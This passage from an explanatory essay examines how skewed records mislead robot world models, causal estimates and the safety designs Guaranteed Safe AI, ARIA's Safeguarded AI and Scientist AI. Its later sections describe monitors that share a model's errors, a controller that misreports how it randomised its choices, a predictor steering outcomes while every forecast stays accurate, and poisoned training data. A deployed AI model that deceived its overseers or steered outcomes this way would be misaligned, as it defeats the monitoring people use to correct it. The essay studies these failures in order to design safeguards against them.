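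Their method, AIM, trains a policy to collect the missing data, using the reward

log q(a|s,s') − log β(a|s) + log ρ(s) − log d(s).

The first two terms are high when the robot's action is easier to infer from the result s' than from the situation alone. The last two are high in situations that matter for the test (ρ) but are rare in the existing data (d). The system re-estimates these quantities after each batch.

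On Push-T, the simulated block-pushing task, the researchers added 500 AIM runs to 3,000 expert demonstrations. Tested on runs by a weak policy, the resulting world model predicted the movements of the robot's pusher at least as well as one trained on 300,000 demonstrations. Adding random runs did not help. In a simple maze, though, random actions from random starting points worked best.

The gain was mostly in predicting the pusher. In a longer test on the same weak policy, the two models predicted the block's position about equally well. On runs where a policy pushed the block away from its usual target, the model with 300,000 demonstrations predicted the block better. All these results come from simulation.

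### Making failures on purpose

A developer who keeps every failure may still have too few. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a robot policy 8,000 times on ten simulated tasks and recorded only 238 failures. Two tasks accounted for 62% of them, and one task had none.

The CureWM method creates failures from successful demonstrations. It leaves the start of a demonstration unchanged and then alters the robot's actions, for example by weakening its grip or opening the gripper early, at several levels of severity. The alterations come from the optimism benchmark *MIRABENCH*. A real or simulated robot carries out the altered actions, and the researchers record whether the task succeeded. They then continue training an existing world model on these results and its original data, without changing its design or training objective.

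The main test used Cosmos Policy, a model that assigns a value to a planned sequence of actions. Xu and colleagues counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They gave the model extra training on 242 failures and 580 successes from altered demonstrations, and tested it on 484 failures kept out of that training. After extra training on the original data alone, the model predicted success for 80% of these failures. Across four CureWM training runs, the mean was 38%, with a range of 30% to 43%.

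The next table covers four groups of tasks. The first figure in each cell is for the model after further training on the original data alone, and the second is for the model after the same amount of training with CureWM. The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a random success a higher value than a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The CureWM figures come from the run with the lowest optimism out of four runs.

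| Task group | Failures rated as successes | Successes rated as failures | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.5% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| Object | 53.8% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

All the altered demonstrations in the training data came from the Goal tasks. The model became better at telling successes from failures on those tasks, but it also rated a larger share of successes as failures. That share rose from 35% to 68% for demonstrations in which the researchers had tilted the robot's wrist. The improvement carried over partly to the Spatial and Object tasks and hardly at all to LIBERO-10.

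LIBERO-10 also shows that low optimism doesn't make a model accurate. After CureWM, the model predicted failure for almost everything. It rated only 9 of 359 failures as successes, but it recognised only 2 of 331 successes. The threshold may partly explain this, because the training values for successful runs are lower when more steps remain, so a success that is far off can have a value below 0.5. But the ranking score, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was also close to chance.

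### Why altered demonstrations taught more

Xu and colleagues also compared CureWM's failures with ordinary ones. They trained one model on 140 failures from altered demonstrations and another on 140 fresh failures by the robot's policy, with the same number per task, the same successful runs and the same amount of training. The success-failure gap is the average value the model gives to successful actions minus the average it gives to failing ones:

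| Training data | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With fresh policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures mostly made the model predict worse outcomes for everything. This is probably because a policy's failures and successes often start from different scenes, so a model can link failure to the scene instead of the action. An altered demonstration starts from the same scene as a successful one, so the main difference is the action.

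However, the test favoured the altered demonstrations because the researchers created the test failures using the same kinds of alteration. A fairer comparison would also test both models on fresh policy failures.

Checking the outcomes mattered as well. In another version, the researchers labelled every altered demonstration as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model looked less optimistic than the properly trained one on the training failures (10% against 17%), but was much more optimistic on the 484 test failures (58% against 30%).

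A physical measurement is sometimes a better way to check an outcome than a camera or a human label. In tests where a real robot picked up a cube, the researchers measured how far the gripper had closed. It stopped at about 0.70 on their scale when it held the cube and reached about 1.00 when it was empty. This showed whether the robot held something, but not whether it held the right cube, so they also used the known positions of the cubes.

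### Better predictions without better control

CureWM also helped on a real robot arm that picked up a cup. Xu and colleagues judged each predicted video by whether its final frame was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. By this measure, the number of failures that the model predicted as successes fell from 27 to 10 out of 30. The comparison model had trained on less varied data (31 recordings against 145), so some of the improvement may come from the extra variety. Training on the cup did not help the model predict failures with the cube.

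Three people who did not know which model had made each video rated the predictions for 15 of the failing actions. At least two of them saw a success in 8 of the 15 videos from the original model and in none from the repaired one.

None of this has yet made robots better at their tasks. On the four groups of simulated tasks, average success was 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% with the same amount of ordinary training. In another simulator, CureWM training that focused on grasping reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, though longer training brought it back to 26. Using the model's values to choose the best of several plans gave no clear benefit, and the researchers did not test whether the repaired model ranks policies more accurately.

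### Correcting a large log with a small experiment

Experiments are usually much smaller than logs. In the earlier example, fast driving added 15.5 crashes per 100 trips in a 400-trip trial, with a standard error of 3.3. The estimate from the log of 10,000 trips has a standard error of only 0.5, but it shows 3.3 fewer crashes, which is off by 18.8.

An analyst could take a weighted average, with weight λ on the log and 1 − λ on the trial. If v is the variance (the squared standard error) of each estimate and b is the log's bias, the weight with the smallest expected squared error is

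λ = v_trial / (v_trial + v_log + b²).

With a bias of 18.8, the log should get a weight of 3% in the combined estimate. If its bias were 1, it should get 90%, and the estimate's typical error would fall from 3.3 to about 1.1.

Nobody knows b, so Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, choose λ by testing it on the experiment. They split the experiment into, say, five parts, combine four of them with the log, and compare the result with the estimate from the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out and keep the λ with the smallest average squared difference. If the log is badly biased, any weight on it pulls the estimate away from the held-out results.

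One test of the combined method used data from a well-known US job-training programme from the 1970s. In a randomised trial with 445 people, training raised yearly earnings by an estimated $1,794. Comparing the trained people with participants in a national survey instead gives an estimated loss of $15,205. The combined method, which uses both sources, gave the survey almost no weight and estimated a gain of $1,761.

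So the method protected the estimate from very misleading data, but the survey added no precision, as the standard error was $672, compared with $658 for the trial alone. When the researchers adjusted for age, education, earlier earnings and other background, the method gave the survey a weight of 0.8 and the combined estimate fell to $1,282, while the trial alone gave $1,671. The true effect is unknown, so they also simulated similar data with a known effect, and the combined method had a larger error than the trial alone in five of six settings.

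The simulations suggest that a log helps when its bias is smaller than the trial's standard error. The method reduced the mean squared error by 10% to 35% when the bias was 0.8 standard errors, but multiplied it by 1.2 to 1.8 when the bias was 2 standard errors, because a small trial can't reliably detect a bias of that size.

Another approach is to estimate the log's error and subtract it. Suppose the 400-trip trial used only cars, and the log shows that fast driving prevents 3.3 crashes per 100 trips for cars and 5.3 for vans. Compared with the trial, the log is off by 18.8 for cars. If it is off by the same amount for vans, fast driving really adds 13.5 crashes per 100 van trips. The trial included no vans, so it can't support this assumption. Fawkes and colleagues show that such corrections need an assumption about how smoothly the error varies.

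Zhang and colleagues tested this type of correction by using random recommendations from late April 2022 to estimate the log's error, then correcting the log for early May. Adding the same amount to every category left an average error of 5.3 percentage points in the share of a video that people watched. A separate correction for each category reduced this to 2.5 points. The corrections lasted for at least a week or so, but the dataset had more random recommendations than ordinary ones, and few companies would accept that many.

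### How much a biased log can add

More logs don't necessarily help. In *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) prove that if an analyst has an experiment and a set of observational studies but knows nothing about the studies' biases, the best estimate uses the experiment alone, however many studies there are. Estimating the average bias from the same studies makes matters worse, because the estimate stays the same while its reported uncertainty shrinks.

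One way to measure bias is to study actions known to have no effect on the outcome. For example, drivers may use heated seats more often on icy days. If the log shows more crashes on trips with heated seats, the difference must come from the weather or something else that the log omits. Several such comparisons would show how large the log's biases tend to be. But the biases they measure have to be similar to the bias of interest, and ice probably affects a driver's choice of speed more than it affects the use of heated seats.

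Even then, the log can add only a limited amount of information. *B-CALM* (Asiaee, 2026) proves that the information a biased study adds to a trial levels off as the study grows. If the remaining uncertainty about the log's bias has a standard deviation of 5 crashes per 100 trips, the log can never add more information than a trial with a standard error of 5 crashes per 100 trips, which on the icy roads would take about 175 trips.

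### Where experiments fall short

Some actions are too dangerous to try. The 400-trip trial led to 53 crashes, while drivers choosing their own speed would have had about 30. No hospital would send pneumonia patients with asthma home at random to find out how many die. If nobody can try an action, its probability in the data stays at zero, and neither weighting nor a larger sample will help.

A developer can sometimes run the experiment somewhere safer, such as a test track, but the results may not carry over. Suppose ice covers 20% of the track and 80% of a town's roads, and fast driving would lead to a crash on 9.6% of trips on the track and 32.4% in the town. If the experimenters record the surface, they can correct for this difference by reweighting the crash rates for icy and dry surfaces. Reweighting can't correct for something the track lacks, such as oncoming traffic. Liao and colleagues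 set out the general condition for using a result directly in a new setting, which is that the differences between the two settings must not affect the outcome once the analyst accounts for the recorded variables.

People may also act differently because they know they are in an experiment. A driver who has to go fast while researchers watch may concentrate harder than usual. Assigning speeds at random doesn't prevent this, and the trial then measures fast driving by unusually attentive drivers. Hiding the experiment within ordinary use helps. The video app placed its random recommendations in users' normal lists, so users had little reason to treat them differently.

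If the agent is supposed to randomise its own choices, it can also misreport how it made them. Suppose the controller on the icy roads reports choosing every speed by a fair coin toss but still takes the ice into account as before. Every fast trip then gets a weight of 2, and the estimated crash rate is the misleading 5.8%. Counting the fast trips won't expose this, because they still make up half of all trips. A separate program that the controller can't influence should draw the random numbers and log the probabilities.

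## What safety proposals assume about training data

Some safety proposals for advanced AI depend on predicting the effects of an AI system's actions before they occur. If developers train the predictor on records, any skew in the records carries over to the safety argument unless the design removes it. Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI state their assumptions in enough detail to check.

### A proof about a model

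Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the chance that somebody gets hurt. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

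A verifier can approve the wrong action even when a proof of this kind is valid. Suppose the specification for the icy roads allows cars to crash on at most 7.45% of trips, the human drivers' rate. The model fitted to their log predicts a crash rate of 5.8% for fast driving and 9.1% for slow, so the verifier approves fast driving and rejects slow, but the true rates are 21% for fast and 5.5% for slow.

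Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator ranks low. A learned model that generates causal explanations ranks higher, and developers test it by checking that it gives serious weight to established scientific models. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher still, as do models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Engineers already build models by hand for aircraft controllers, but developers may have to use machine learning for something as complex as the world economy.

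Many learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. In theory, Bayesian induction solves this by keeping a probability for every theory T instead of choosing one:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) P(T),

where D is the data and P(T) is the prior, the weight a theory has before the data arrive. Exact calculation is usually infeasible, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximations that improve with more computing power.

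Bayesian induction helps with the icy roads, but only if the prior takes hidden ice seriously. The icy world and the world where only speed matters give the log the same probability, so no number of trips changes their relative weights:

| Prior weight on the icy world | Predicted crash rate, fast | Predicted crash rate, slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 13.4% | 7.3% |
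| 100% | 21.0% | 5.5% |

With a weight of 10%, the verifier still approves fast driving. With 50%, it correctly approves only slow driving.

A stricter verifier could require the specification to hold in every plausible world. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend overestimating possible effects where feasible, and suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. The bounds from the sensitivity parameter Γ could serve the same purpose. But with Γ = 9, the worst-case crash rates are 29% for fast driving and 45.5% for slow, so the verifier's proofs would be sound but it would reject both options.

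### Whether the model can be accurate enough

Critics may object that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. With ε = 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

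ε is hard to find because the limit has to hold for the actions the AI system will take, and Cornish and colleagues showed that no one can certify this from records alone.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system would need to execute complicated plans reliably to threaten humanity, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models are too. This suggests that an accurate model can exist, but not that developers can learn one from their records. The AI system might have made its model accurate by running its own experiments, in which case developers would have to elicit that knowledge from it.

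Finally, they reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage when an engineer writes the equations. But a simulator fitted to the icy-road log also relies on the assumption that nothing unrecorded influenced the drivers, and an auditor may miss that assumption unless the developers state it.

### Catching a wrong model in use

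Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate. Switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so they propose a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. Developers could also approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing the approval.

Monitoring would catch the icy-road error, but only after about ten crashes. If every car drives fast, the model predicts about three crashes in the first 50 trips, and there will be about ten. If the model were right, the chance of ten or more would be below one in 1,000, so ten crashes are strong evidence of a fault. That evidence would come far too late if the first failure were a catastrophe.

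An earlier warning sign, such as wheel slip, would help if the developers knew how often to expect it. But if they had recorded wheel slip on the original trips, the model might have learned about the ice from the start.

A monitor can also share the model's error. A model fitted to the records of the workers who concealed failures predicts that action A fails 4% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. A monitor that uses the same kind of record gives the same 4% estimate.

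### What became of the UK programme

Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Part of the programme was to use AI to help experts build models of complex real-world systems.

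The programme has since moved away from that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme decided to stop selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that many of the required capabilities would probably arrive anyway. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18m from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

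The programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. First-round projects continue, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

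The change reduces the programme's problem with skewed records but doesn't solve it. To verify software, engineers can derive much of the model from the code and the hardware design, so they depend less on records of what people chose to do.

World models remain part of the plan, and two of its aims are relevant to skewed data. The modelling language should be able to express Knightian uncertainty, where an analyst knows the range of possibilities but not their probabilities. This would suit bounds like those on the icy roads. Ammann also keeps runtime monitoring as an extra layer of defence.

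For scientific models of epidemics or the climate, Ammann suggests that verification may need to check consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is easier to check, but a prediction can be consistent with skewed records and still be wrong, as the 5.8% crash rate is.

### Storing a claim as a claim

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe Scientist AI, whose central part is a predictor with no goals of its own. It estimates the probability that a statement is true, and other software can use it as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions. Training pushes its answers towards

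Pₙ(·) = P₀(·|Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is a dataset of n observations, and Pₙ, the posterior, is what a perfect Bayesian reasoner would believe after seeing the data.

Before training, a process called contextualisation sorts the data into two types. Direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter as facts. Almost everything else enters as a record that somebody said something, with its source and date. For example, the dataset might record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The predictor treats the claim itself as a hypothesis and estimates its probability from all the evidence. In training, it must consider a claim's truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it.

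This is a good safeguard against false reports. For the Chinese air pollution figures, the dataset would record that a city reported a certain level on a certain date. The predictor could then compare the report with satellite readings, and attribute the jump in reported pollution when monitoring was automated to a change in reporting.

A falsified measurement is more dangerous because it may enter the dataset as a fact. The mathematics treats every observation in the dataset as true, so later evidence can't overturn a false one. Suppose the workers tamper with a sensor that logs job results, and it records 960 successes for action A when 60 of those jobs failed. If the records enter as facts, the predictor has to treat all 960 jobs as successes, but if they enter as "the sensor reported success", it can infer from later breakdowns that about 6% of the reports are false.

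Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualisation may introduce rare errors. They recommend checking for suspicious data and, where safety is at stake, being more cautious or giving no answer. They say that contextualisation only partly protects against planted data and does not rule out attacks on the contextualiser. The paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm.

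Developers could store every sensor reading as a report rather than as a fact, but the predictor would then have fewer facts on which to base its other judgements. They therefore have to decide which instruments to trust when they build the dataset.

### Which true statements get recorded

Scientist AI also formally represents how true statements come to be recorded. For each observation i, a selection variable Xᵢ identifies which statement somebody recorded. The predictor should then learn both from the fact that the statement is true and from the fact that somebody recorded it rather than another.

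Suppose a dataset holds 200 grasps, all successful. Perhaps the grasp always works and the developers kept every attempt, or perhaps it works 20% of the time and they deleted the failures. A learner that assumes they kept everything will rule out the second explanation, because at a 20% success rate the probability of 200 successes in a row is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. If the learner instead allows for selection, both explanations predict 200 successful records, so the data don't favour either. If it gave them equal weight at the start, it still does, and it predicts a 60% chance that the next attempt will succeed.

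The selection variables prevent false certainty here, but determining which explanation is right still takes outside evidence, such as a count of attempts.

Bengio and colleagues call a causal model correct only if conditioning the prior on it gives the true distribution of everything, including the selection variables. They assume at least one such model exists, because natural language, mathematics and computer code can express any known scientific theory. But their causal models contain equations for the statements but not for the selection variables, so the prior has to supply the link between what is true and what gets recorded. If the prior gives too little weight to the possibility that developers deleted failures, the predictor will be overconfident.

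The paper also requires the data to be informative. Let W be the causal model, O everything observable, and I the mutual information. The requirement is that

I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W) as n → ∞.

The requirement is that a large enough dataset must eventually reveal as much about the causal model as all possible observations would. "Observable" covers only what has some chance of entering the data, or follows from things that do. So if nobody ever records ice or assigns a speed, the icy-road log can meet the requirement in the limit and still fit both worlds. The requirement also sets no standard for a dataset of any particular size.

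Neither requirement excludes data that somebody has chosen in order to mislead. Bengio and colleagues say the data must not be adversarially constructed so that deploying the resulting predictor has a particular effect. They think such data would be hard to construct, especially after contextualisation, and very unlikely to arise by accident. They write that ruling out such attacks "lies outside the scope of the present analysis".

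This optimism is more convincing for false claims than for selective truths. If a fleet operator sends only freshly serviced cars on logged routes, the measurements are genuine and contextualisation correctly stores them as facts, but they don't represent the whole fleet. Data are unlikely to be skewed towards a specific harmful plan by accident, but an accidental skew can still cause harm, as when the icy-road log promotes speeding without anyone having designed it to.

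Bengio and colleagues partly address hidden manipulation. If the evidence suggests that a malicious agent shaped the data, an honest predictor should give that possibility weight, which raises its estimates of harm. So if the dataset also contained the fleet's service schedules, the predictor might infer what the operator was doing and expect ordinary cars to perform worse.

### Training that ignores consequences

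Scientist AI also aims to prevent the predictor from shaping the world to suit itself. Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it may not reward or select a predictor based on what happens when people use its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those consequences.

In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any chance of a rise that the predictor announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. The predictor could steer the number to 10 by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. Every forecast would be accurate, so a test of accuracy would not detect the steering.

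The formal definition requires that if two futures are mirror images and the prior doesn't distinguish between them, training must not favour one over the other. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer towards 10, because it would have to steer equally towards −10. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to be symmetric, rather than every predictor it produces, because a half-trained predictor will make asymmetric errors. They acknowledge that the requirement is hard to test from outside.

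In practice, the dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. Events after deployment can enter only the dataset for a later run, and only after contextualisation. The predictor also treats its own released answers as interventions, which avoids the self-delusion described earlier.

Using a fixed dataset removes the current run's reward for influencing future data, but it does not undo the influence other agents have already had on the dataset. Before training starts, drivers have avoided icy roads, workers have hidden their failures and developers have deleted bad runs.

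Some feedback also remains between runs, because the results of one predictor's advice can enter the next dataset. Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes must not influence which future predictors developers select. Companies may find this hard to maintain, because keeping the designs their customers like means selecting predictors by their consequences. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, selecting among learners often revealed an incentive that ordinary training had left hidden.

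### Safe according to the posterior

The main safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It compares predictors with similar training losses and gives the bound

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C should be small because training never rewards harm. They do not calculate either number for a real system.

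In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 risky messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

Skewed data can make such errors occur together. If users harmed by a certain kind of reply tend to leave the service, their later records will be missing, and the posterior may rate that kind of reply as harmless. A predictor that learned this one false estimate could make all 10,000 errors. It would not count as dangerous under the theorem, because the definition of danger uses the posterior's own estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

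The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. In the icy-roads example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the answer is "drive fast", and everybody follows it. Drivers crash on 7.45% of trips without the answer and 21% with it. That raises the log-odds by 1.19, so an accurate guardrail would withhold the answer.

A posterior that gives no weight to the icy world predicts that the crash rate will fall to 5.8%, so the guardrail releases the answer. With a weight of 50%, the posterior predicts 13.4%, an increase of 0.65, and the guardrail withholds the answer. With a weight of 10%, the guardrail releases it.

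The advice and the guardrail fail together because both come from the same posterior. A second predictor with the same prior and records would make the same mistake, but data from a few hundred trips at randomly assigned speeds would shift almost all the probability to the icy world.
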